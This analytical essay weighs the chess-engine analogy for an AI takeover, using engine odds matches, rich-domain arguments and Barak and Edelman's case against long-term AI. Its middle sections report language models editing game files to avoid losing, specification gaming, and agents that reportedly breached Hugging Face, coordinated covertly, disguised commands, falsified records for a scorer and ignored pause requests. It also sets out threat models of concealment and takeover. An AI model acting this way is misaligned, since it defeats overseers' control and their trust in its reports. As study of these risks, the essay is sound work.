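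Barnett and colleagues direct their charge of unfalsifiability mainly at Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of what AIs will want, and only indirectly at the claim that a hostile AI would win. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none that anyone can test on earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the friendliness of today's chatbots, because companies train them to sound friendly whatever is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. Their complaint would also apply to the claim about winning if its supporters dismissed every failure by an AI by saying that a smarter one would have succeeded.

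Defenders of the analogy reply that their forecast was always about the outcome. Like the forecast that Kasparov would beat Mr. G, it can be tested even if nobody can name the moves. On this view, "It would find another way" is not an evasion, because the forecast never relied on a particular route. It relied only on a general account of capability, in which a more capable agent finds ways around a wider range of obstacles.

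The forecast that humans won't survive advanced AI is hard to check, because if it came true, there might be nobody left to record it. That doesn't make the forecast empty or false. Some optimistic forecasts are equally hard to check for the same reason. If two people expect the same progress in AI and disagree only about whether humans survive the end of it, no earlier event can show which of them is right.

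I think this answers the charge that the claim is meaningless, but it doesn't justify much confidence in it. For that, the general account of capability would have to pass tests on weaker systems. It seems to predict that as AIs improve, they will more often get around restrictions their makers thought were sound, and more often beat people who are actively trying to stop them. There is now some evidence on the first prediction and much less on the second.

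### Strong play with familiar moves

One Effective Altruism Forum essay cites AlphaZero's record as evidence for its conclusion that "superintelligence is not omnipotence." Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game. But AlphaZero lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish, according to the essay.

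The essay puts more emphasis on how ordinary most of AlphaZero's play was. The program rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and it controlled the centre, captured pieces and protected its king as humans do, only more consistently. It found no secret shortcut to winning, and experts can usually explain why one of its moves is a serious candidate, even if they can't say why it is better than the alternatives. The essay predicts that a superintelligence asked to build a fusion power plant would behave similarly, starting from known ways of confining plasma, running imperfect simulations, and choosing experiments to improve its designs.

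All this counts against the idea that a superintelligence's moves would mostly look like magic. It doesn't mean the grandmasters would win, and the author bets that they would lose to moves they could largely understand. An AI that only earned money, bought computers, hired people and reinvested the proceeds would be following a plan that anyone could describe, and it might still become very hard to stop. People do at least know how to watch for ordinary plans.

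A very strong player can still have odd weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything. A human quickly sees that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the draw under the 50-move rule. An opponent can exploit a weakness like this only by steering the game into such a position. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that sometimes nobody finds a winning plan because none exists.

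Chess may be a poor guide to how surprising a superintelligence would be. The Forum essay acknowledges that Go looks different. A reader commenting on the essay suggests ordering games by how many strategies they allow, from tic-tac-toe through chess to Go, and extrapolating from there. If strong play becomes more surprising as games allow more strategies, the real world should produce more surprises than any of them.

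### Winning off the board

*Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines richness relative to human intelligence. A domain is rich to the extent that

1. its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and
2. what people know about how the domain works doesn't let them easily rule out that some event could happen or some goal be reached.

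The entry sketches a scale that starts with "logical" tic-tac-toe, the game as a set of abstract rules. Next come logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go because its players can also do things like bribe the referee.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess without playing better moves. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, switch the pieces when he isn't looking, or sabotage the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. A discussion in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, adds that chess exists in the real world only as particular implementations. In a software version, a player might enter a few strange inputs that trigger a programming error and win before the opponent has moved a pawn.

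A well-known experiment shows that a program doesn't need to be clever to find a strategy people hadn't considered. *Rich domain* describes how an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, once used transistors as a radio to get a clock signal, a physical effect that helped it meet its target. Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. He notes that even an agent less competent than they are can be uncontainable, because it may search where they don't. Most anecdotes about surprising algorithms, he adds, can be read this way, so on their own they are weak evidence about who would win a conflict.

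Arbital's rough rule, based on this argument, is that people should give any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements have proofs. The number is a judgement rather than a calculation. Everything may be connected to everything else, but an agent can't necessarily make use of the connections. In the entry's example, a pebble thrown on Earth affects the Moon through gravity, but nobody expects even a superintelligence to steer anything with it.

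It is also unclear whether a richer world makes greater intelligence more decisive. Two commenters on the LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* disagree about this. One thinks the "game of life" is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably decide it. The other replies that real actions take place under great uncertainty, so an advantage might show only on average over a long time and count for little in a single struggle. Because more options create more ways to fail as well as to win, a rich domain supports the modest conclusion of the chess analogy but not the ambitious one.

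### Language models that were losing at chess

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested something close to Arbital's example. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that Palisade's Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish had language models play Stockfish and observed what they did when losing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, edited the game's files in a substantial fraction of trials instead of accepting defeat. These included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are of an older type, tried similar workarounds only after an explicit hint that normal play would not work.

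Stockfish's skill at choosing moves did not protect the file that stored the position. An observer who compared only the two players' ratings would have missed the decisive option of changing that file. But any person who knows that a file holds the position can think of changing it.

Winning this way was also easy because Stockfish doesn't protect its files or react when a piece is moved illegally. A human opponent would at least object to the illegal move. The study therefore shows that some models will go outside the rules when they are losing, but not how well they would do against an opponent who expected it.

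Later work suggests that the behaviour is general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task in a way its author didn't intend. It finds this behaviour in models from all the leading AI companies, and reports that training models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards, increases it substantially. Models also exploited loopholes more often when they put more effort into reasoning, which fits the prediction that more capable systems get round more restrictions. However, the results don't show how much of this comes from reasoning itself and how much from habits learned when similar tricks were rewarded in training. In most test environments at least one model rarely cheated, so greater ability doesn't automatically lead to cheating.

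### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

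METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared software repository into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They already knew how to work out the flags by cheating, but believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

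In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had expected a few separate breakouts, or perhaps one agent with several helpers, and had assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers. She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, or to research ways of falsifying the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the team examined contained commands disguised as other commands.

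This is better evidence of unforeseen routes than the chess study. The people who set up the barriers didn't expect agents to cross them in this way, and an experienced investigator misunderstood what had happened even after OpenAI had announced the basic facts. Yet many of the individual steps would have been familiar to any security professional. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used publicly exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws, as human hackers do. The surprise was mostly how many agents worked together and how long they kept going. The Forum essay found something similar in AlphaZero, where familiar moves added up to superhuman play.

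The agents were skilled at breaking into computers, but their attack failed as a plan, and they evidently misjudged what was worth getting. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack didn't raise their scores. They also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Much of the effort therefore went into tasks that no model had solved, including some that were impossible.

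The incident also bears on one of Kraus's objections to *If Anyone Builds It*. He finds it implausible that nobody in the book's story of an AI takeover seems to suspect a rogue AI. At OpenAI, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the team's findings were. Staff then rebuilt the repository, which happened to erase an earlier message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. So people can miss warning signs for weeks, as in the story, though OpenAI did eventually recognise what it was dealing with.

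Cotra says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It could then spread as newer models joined it, until the company, and eventually governments, depended on systems it controlled. The July incident is some evidence for the start of that path, but nobody has observed the later steps.

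The incident also didn't test the agents against people who knew they were in a contest. OpenAI was running the evaluations with reduced safeguards, and the agents, by Cotra's account, weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. They tampered with records to fool an automated scorer, not the staff. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and locked away the model mainly responsible. The incident doesn't show whether OpenAI could have done this if the agents had been trying to prevent it.

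## How large a handicap can better play overcome?

The child facing Stockfish in Yudkowsky's TIME article has as many pieces as the engine, but a new AI would start with far less than humanity. Critics of the analogy therefore ask how engines do when they begin a game short of material. Chess players of very different strengths have long played such games, known as games at material odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

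### An amateur against Stockfish

A blogger called titotal tested this with chess games, described in the LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* The post responds to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger objected that an amateur can beat one with an extra queen.

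On the chess site Lichess, titotal had ratings of 1200 in blitz (games of a few minutes) and 1600 in slower "rapid" games. An online calculator converted these to about 1100 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation. The opponent was Stockfish 14 at the site's highest level, with one second per move and an estimated rating of 3549. Without a handicap, titotal would be expected to score about one point in 1.3 million games, according to the Elo formula.

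At queen odds, where Stockfish starts without its queen, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten, after blundering a queen. titotal's plan was to leave nothing undefended, avoid clever tactics and exchange pieces at every chance. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30, so the human has 30% more. If the players then exchange all their bishops and knights, each side loses 12 points, the count is 27 to 18, and the human has 50% more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

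The other handicaps were harder. At odds of two bishops, titotal lost the first and third games and won the second and fourth. At rook odds, titotal needed about 20 games to draw and about 30 more to win. At knight odds, titotal played a few games and lost them all.

The post converts these results into equivalent ratings, meaning the rating someone would need to do as well against Stockfish with no handicap. For an expected score s, the Elo formula gives

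equivalent rating = 3549 − 400 × log₁₀((1 − s)/s)

| Handicap | Games described | Win rate | Equivalent rating in the post | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 50 | 2% | about 2750 | 2873 |
| Two bishops | 4 | about 50% | about 3549 | 3549 |
| Queen | 10 | 90% | about 3900 | 3931 |

Only the rook figure is clearly wrong. A player rated 2750 would score about 1% against Stockfish, half of titotal's score, and counting the draw as half a point would raise the recomputed figure to about 2945. This error doesn't affect the argument, but the small samples matter more, since two wins in four games give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the true win rate.

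A rook helped much less than two bishops, although by the familiar piece values two bishops are worth only one point more. titotal attributes this to the rook starting locked in a corner and being most useful late in the game. Until the rook gets out, the human is in effect playing Stockfish on level terms, and by then most of the human's lead has gone. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) supports this, arguing that the familiar values apply to endgames. At the start of the game, it values a bishop at about 3.5, a rook at about 4 and a queen at about 8, counting a particular pawn as 1. If these values simply add up, a rook is then worth only a little over half as much as two bishops.

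From these games, titotal concludes that some imbalances of resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome, and suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a smarter one that had escaped it. The games do refute the idea that the better player wins from any starting position, but they are a poor guide to how large the imbalance must be, even in chess. One reader objected that Stockfish's evaluation network had never trained on such positions, whereas titotal had worked out a plan for them. If so, an engine built for odds games should be able to overcome a larger handicap, and later results confirm this.

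### Grandmasters against engines

Engines have played strong humans with a handicap for years. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2½–1½ in four games at small handicaps such as a pawn or a few free moves. In 2020 it gave a knight to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, in what *Man vs. Machine* calls the first formal rapid match on record at those odds between a grandmaster and any opponent. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that many experts expected Smerdon to lose heavily. Smerdon admits in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he gave the piece back almost at once in the first game, but he lost only that game and won the other five.

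The remaining matches in the table are against Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. "3 min + 2 s" means the human starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with each move.

| Date | Human side | Handicap | Human's time | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon (against Komodo) | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 5–1 |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 7–3 |
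| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | ½–8½ |
| March 2025 | Levy Rozman | Queen | 5 min + 3 s | 3–2 |
| Spring 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
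| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Between their matches, the Leela team switched to a network trained for odds games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). But all six of Liang's losses came in the ten games at 3 min + 2 s. He won one of the four slower games and drew the other three.

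In a match at knight odds, former US champion Joel Benjamin had an hour per game, while Leela moved in about a second. After Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third, the team let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it scored 3–2 over the last five games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run Leela's odds games, acknowledges in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that this could be a coincidence (Blass, 2025). The Vietnamese press report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress) attributes Benjamin's two wins to closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which engines have long played poorly. Later, when he had a lead to protect, Benjamin accepted draws in two games where he was ahead in material.

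Shorter games went much worse for the humans. Kaufman reported in the same thread that Caruana, then second in the FIDE rankings, had lost. He also reported that Leela, playing one-minute games at queen odds against players with Lichess ratings above 3000, won 338, drew 50 and lost 58, a score of 81%. A post quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) records that Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster), narrowly beat the queen-odds version with five minutes and three extra seconds a move. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) covered Nakamura's 14–2 defeat at knight odds. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he expected the extra rook in his next match to help more than it did.

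In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) complains that such fast games prove little because it is too easy to overlook something simple. Kaufman replies that strong players rarely agree to long games for modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He suggests subtracting several hundred points from Leela's blitz performance to estimate how it would do in slow games. In his experience, humans lose partly through blunders and partly because Leela outplays them, though losses at full queen odds usually involve a fairly obvious blunder.

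The Jerusalem event in November 2025 tested the objection. The humans had 90 minutes each and were playing for prize money. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once on its main graphics card. It still scored 22 points out of 31 at rook odds. By the Elo formula, that is a performance rating of 2321, 155 points above the humans' average of 2166. No human won a game with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, which uses engine analysis to rate a player's moves, and some lost with 90–92%.

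In the same year, Leela achieved a performance rating of 2909 in rook-odds games at 3 min + 2 s against members of the world's top 50. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the gap of about 600 points to the humans' extra thinking time. It estimates that in slow games, an even match would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Extra time therefore helped the humans too, and people might not have it against an AI that thinks faster than they do.

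The newest result in the table comes from a challenge that Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). It offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at 3 min + 1 s before Xiong won the prize, after a losing first day. Nobody else came out ahead at that speed. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the humans had many chances to make mistakes, even though they started from a position that an ordinary player in Leela's place would resign.

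### Why training for odds helps

An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best replies. If it starts a knight down, every move should lose against perfect play, so it has little basis for choosing a move that is hard to answer over one that is easy to answer.

Leela's programmers first changed the assumption with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine search as if its opponent were weaker. Sadler (2024), in *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, uses it to look for promising openings against an imaginary opponent rated 400 points lower. The version that lost to Navara was a normal network with Contempt switched on. The team then trained networks further on knight-odds games between that version and an engine that imitates strong human play (Leela Chess Zero, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). This training rewards moves that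 humanlike opponents handle badly, even when a perfect opponent could refute them.

One result is that Leela avoids even exchanges. Kaufman points out that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, although the difference is one point in both cases. Each even exchange makes the lead a larger share of the remaining material, so the player who is behind avoids exchanges and the player who is ahead seeks them, which is titotal's method.

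*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess blog post, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but he also won't take advantage of someone who always plays rock. To do that he has to play paper, and then an opponent who notices can switch to scissors. Similarly, in an example from the post, Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange. An engine of Leela's strength would probably punish the retreat, but humans often don't. Leela also steers for pawn structures that few people have experience with. Kaufman disputes that this works only on humans, because the team's tests show large gains against programs that imitate human play. He concedes that the gain is probably smaller against traditional engines.

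A drawback of this approach is that people can learn Leela's habits. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess user describes finding a way to beat the knight-odds version by trial and error over many games. Humanity might not get many attempts against a hostile superintelligence. However, the AI would also lack the practice Leela had against a realistic copy of its opponent. It could learn a great deal about individual people from text and conversation, but it could hardly rehearse a conflict with a whole civilisation thousands of times.

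### Why a handicap is worth more to a stronger player

Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight, while titotal lost every game against Stockfish with the same advantage. The engines were different, but most of the gap in results comes from the players' skill, since an extra piece only helps a player who can hold on to it.

In remarks quoted by titotal, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth more rating points when the players are stronger. He thinks it makes up for a gap of about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master. When Kaufman, rated about 2400, gave knight odds to students, the games were about even if the student was rated around 1800, a gap of about 600 points. He guesses that an 1800 player can give knight odds to a 1400 player, a 1400 player to an 1100 player, and an 1100 player to a 900 player. For an average eight-year-old, the knight may be worth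 only 50 points.

The reason is that weak players constantly give pieces away. Suppose two beginners each lose four pieces a game through blunders. One extra knight at the start will often make no difference to who wins. If two masters each blunder a piece once in 20 games, the player with the extra knight will usually still have it at the end. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

So how strong titotal's argument is depends on how well humanity uses what it has. One reader of the post compares people to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. On this view, humanity's armies and factories help it about as much as an extra knight helps the child. Another reader compares governments and companies to a Stockfish whose processor slows down whenever its pieces are too far from a small area of the board, because leaders spend much of their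 effort holding coalitions together and guarding against rivals.

These comparisons may be too pessimistic, since institutions do some things badly but others, such as air traffic control, very well. But the comparisons do address the right question, which is how often people would waste their resources. Without some estimate of that, the total amount of human resources is not very informative.

### Fortresses

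Sometimes even a perfect player can't win with an advantage in pieces. In a fortress, the side with less material has a barrier that the other side can't break through. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a drawn position of this kind that Stockfish mistakes for a win for White. The post argues that the engine therefore isn't a chess superintelligence, if the term means understanding the game better than all humans in all situations.

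The post's author also came across a fortress while solving puzzles with a friend. About ten moves into their analysis, they were two pawns ahead but couldn't get at the enemy king. The engine's preferred line was one it evaluated as winning, and its evaluation changed to a draw only when they played through the moves one at a time. The author adds that Leela does no better on such positions.

A reader replies that Stockfish's developers may have other priorities. They test every change by playing versions of the program against each other, and code for detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify its complexity. The reader thinks they could fairly easily build a slightly weaker Stockfish without the fault. The author suspects a deeper problem, that engines evaluate positions part by part while humans see them as a whole, and mentions composed puzzles hundreds of moves long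 that people can solve because every move is forced.

Neither account is very reassuring. The author concludes that an AI could be worse than people at some tasks and still take over, just as Stockfish beats everyone despite its weakness with fortresses. The odds matches fit this conclusion, since Leela has the same weakness and still beat Nakamura when it started without a rook.

Still, blocked positions can save a weaker player. In the thread about Nakamura's match, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who had a Lichess rating of 2082, describes playing 14 blitz games against the rook-odds version of Leela. He lost 11½–2½, with five draws. In two of the draws, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves while Leela found no way in. People who want to contain an AI might likewise be content with a draw. But a chess player can be sure that no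 piece will get around the locked pawns, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

### What would count as an extra queen?

In the post on brains and brawn, titotal doesn't claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a war with an AGI. It would have to be far larger than a 30% advantage in numbers, because generals have won battles while badly outnumbered. titotal also accepts that secret information, new technology and betrayal, which chess lacks, would favour the more intelligent side. But people could have an enormous material advantage if they discovered a rogue AI early. It would still rely on them for electricity and servers, and its intelligence wouldn't easily protect it from a missile fired at its data centre.

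Real-world resources also count only if their owners commit them, whereas all of a chess player's pieces are in the game from the first move. One reader argues that small differences in skill can outweigh large differences in wealth, since the Chinese government had far more money than OpenAI but could not match its language models at the time. Another replies that China hadn't put all its money into trying. The same could be true early in a conflict with an AI, when most of the world's resources would still be in use elsewhere.

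The most serious reply comes from another reader, who asks why an AI that could not win an open conflict wouldn't hide its intentions and wait until it could. In an odds game, both players know they are opponents, and the engine has to start a queen down. A chess player can gain material only by getting a pawn to the far end of the board, whereas an AI could earn money, acquire computers and make itself useful to people who would later protect it. By the time anyone recognised the conflict, the handicap might have disappeared.

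Waiting has its own risks. The developer might replace the AI with a newer model that has different goals, and the longer the AI's plan depends on secrecy, the more chances investigators or others have to discover it. Meanwhile, other AIs, including weaker ones that people control, would be gaining resources.

An engine also can't switch to a game in which its missing queen doesn't matter. Just as the language models edited the chess file, an AI with no army might look for another kind of contest, such as one over computer networks or public opinion. The odds matches therefore apply best to an open conflict that begins while the AI is still short of resources, the kind of conflict a capable AI would have most reason to avoid.

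## What did the 2022 essay on "3-dimensional chess" argue?

*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, starts from the point that people in a conflict with a hostile AI could use other AI systems against it. The humans in the odds matches had to play without a computer. Caruana would hardly have lost so heavily if he could have consulted Stockfish. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard, and Edelman was a doctoral student there at the time. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates their post to 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

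"Three-dimensional chess" is a common expression for a strategy too intricate for opponents to follow. Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could take over the world with such a strategy, though they expect AI to surpass people within a few decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that a single system will one day far outperform all humans in many fields. They present their claims as more likely true than false. A note on the LessWrong version adds that the views are closer to Barak's than to Edelman's, and Edelman conceded several points in the discussion that followed.

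### Short-term and long-term AI

The essay defines "goal" in a way that can apply to machines. An agent has goal X if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve X, subject to its other aims and constraints. Chess experts do something similar when they work out what AlphaZero was aiming for in one of its games.

In the essay, a goal is long-term if achieving it takes as much planning as "take over the world and kill all the humans". Planning on that scale covers long periods, complicated circumstances and many other agents. It might involve founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and secretly building laboratories. Choosing a strategy to maximise a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, while designing a bridge, writing a program to a specification and choosing stocks to hold for a week are short-term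 goals.

Short-term AI covers systems whose work people can judge on delivery, while long-term AI covers systems that pursue strategies over years. For example, engineers can test a bridge design against standard measures before anyone builds it, even though the bridge has to stand for a century, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. Short-term AI can also take actions, such as driving a car or trading shares.

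The essay also lists winning a chess game as a short-term goal, which makes Stockfish a short-term AI. So if the chess-engine analogy shows how far machines can surpass people, it shows this for the kind of AI that people could also have on their side.

Some of the boundaries are doubtful. A reader of Barak's blog objected that scientists often pursue long-term goals. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Meanwhile, many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election.

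A commenter on LessWrong raised the harder case of an AI that writes a plan for long-term profit and is rewarded according to the profit a model predicts. Its developers can score the plan the day it arrives, even though it covers years. Edelman, posting as benedelman, first called this a long-term goal. After a clarification, he conceded that it might be a middle ground but still thought it was closer to long-term AI. If such systems work, an AI can plan for the long term even when its work can be judged on delivery.

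### Two hypotheses about losing control

Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control from humanity only if two hypotheses are true:

1. "There will exist a powerful AI that has long-term goals."
2. "In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful."

The first is necessary because an AI without long-term goals can't have the goal of taking over the world. The authors treat the existence of an AI with long-term goals as an open question but assume it for the sake of argument.

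The essay adds Hypothesis 2 because a hostile AI would have to overpower the humanity of its own time, which would have powerful short-term AI to write software, find security flaws, design weapons and watch for suspicious activity. If these systems were as good as the hostile AI at the work that decides a conflict, the hostile AI would have no large advantage. It would have one only if long-term AI were so much more useful that any country or company restricting itself to short-term AI fell far behind.

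The argument assumes that people will have the short-term systems and that the systems will do what people want. But even if short-term AI could be as powerful as any other kind, developers might accidentally give most of their best systems long-term goals. Humanity would then lack the help that the argument depends on. One can read Hypothesis 2 broadly enough to cover this case, but then it is no longer a claim about which kind of AI plans better. The most important replies to the essay focus on this gap in the argument.

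### The AI CEO and the AI adviser

To compare the two sides, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI in every role.

An AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and perhaps suggests some, but a human decides. The adviser must also be able to explain how a decision would improve something people can measure. For example, it could explain that selling a product at a loss would increase market share. A manager can follow that reasoning, watch the market share and change course if it doesn't rise.

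An AI CEO chooses a whole long-term strategy. Its steps need not improve any measure along the way, no short explanation shows why it is good, and only those who follow it to the end benefit, so people would have to follow it blindly. The essay compares this to a chess engine that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every sequence of replies. The only justification may be the game tree itself, which grows exponentially with depth. If the opponent has 30 possible replies each time and the engine has one prepared answer to each, a plan covering five successive replies has 30^5, or about 24 million, lines to check.

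Barak and Edelman see little evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games, mainly because the world is too chaotic for anyone to foresee it far ahead. Something soon happens that even a plan with millions of branches doesn't cover. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy disputes this use of chaos theory. Barak and Edelman add that company boards would be unlikely to trust an AI CEO blindly, given how much people disagree even about the merits of human ones. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition, which would make excellent decisions it couldn't explain, but they say that nothing in the record of deep learning supports the idea. They think a great chief executive's gut feeling is often about which measure to prioritize, such as growth over profit, rather than about particular moves.

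A reader of Barak's blog objected that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while the essay would have to show that none exists. The reader also found the arguments too informal for such a conclusive title. The complaint about the title is reasonable, but the text claims only that such strategies are unlikely to give an insurmountable advantage.

Another commenter wondered how long the human chief executive would stay in charge. If the adviser's suggestions are usually right and the human usually accepts them, the firm effectively has an AI CEO with a human assistant. Someone replied that the firm with a human at the top might still do better because other people would trust it more, and trust matters a lot when gaining power depends on allies. That seems right while customers and governments are human, but that trust matters less in trades where most of the counterparties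 are machines.

### Building long-term AI

The rest of the essay's argument assumes that developers will keep building AI by using enormous amounts of data and computation to adjust a system so that it does better on some objective.

Barak and Edelman first suggest that people may be able to take a powerful long-term AI and extract parts that are just as useful but have only short-term goals. Researchers can already find useful internal representations in neural networks, and ideas from AlphaZero helped to improve Stockfish. But the Stockfish example doesn't support their suggestion, because both programs only try to win chess games, so neither is a long-term AI by the essay's own definition. A critical commenter wrote that nobody knew how to extract such parts even in principle, and Edelman agreed that it would more likely than not be extremely hard.

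The essay also assumes that checking an idea is easier than finding it, as is often true in chess. Physicists needed centuries to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. In the same way, a powerful AI might explain its reasoning to a much weaker checker. The AI CEO's strategy is an exception, because it has no short explanation to check. The essay answers that such strategies are rarely worthwhile, so this part of the argument depends on the world being unpredictable.

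The authors also think that an AI can't improve itself without limit by rewriting its own code. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the data and computation used to train it, suggest that a given amount of hardware limits the ability a model can reach. A critic replied that research keeps lowering the computation needed for a given result, and roughly guessed that doubling the research effort cuts it by a factor of four. Edelman answered that in the studies he had seen, better designs reduced the computation by a constant factor but hardly changed how fast performance improved with scale. Both agreed that unlimited rapid self-improvement was unrealistic, so little else in the essay depends on the exact numbers.

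The most mathematical claim is about reinforcement learning. Suppose that a system receives a reward only after completing a task of H steps, and that at each step it has a probability q of reaching a dead end. The chance that an attempt earns any reward is then

(1 − q)^H

which shrinks exponentially as H grows. With a 1% risk at each step, the numbers are as follows.

| Steps before the reward | Chance of a reward | Average attempts per reward |
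|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^−44 | out of reach |

The system learns almost nothing about what to do instead from attempts that earn no reward. A chess program can fail many times and still learn, because it can return to any position and try something else, but a company can't go back to last January to try another strategy.

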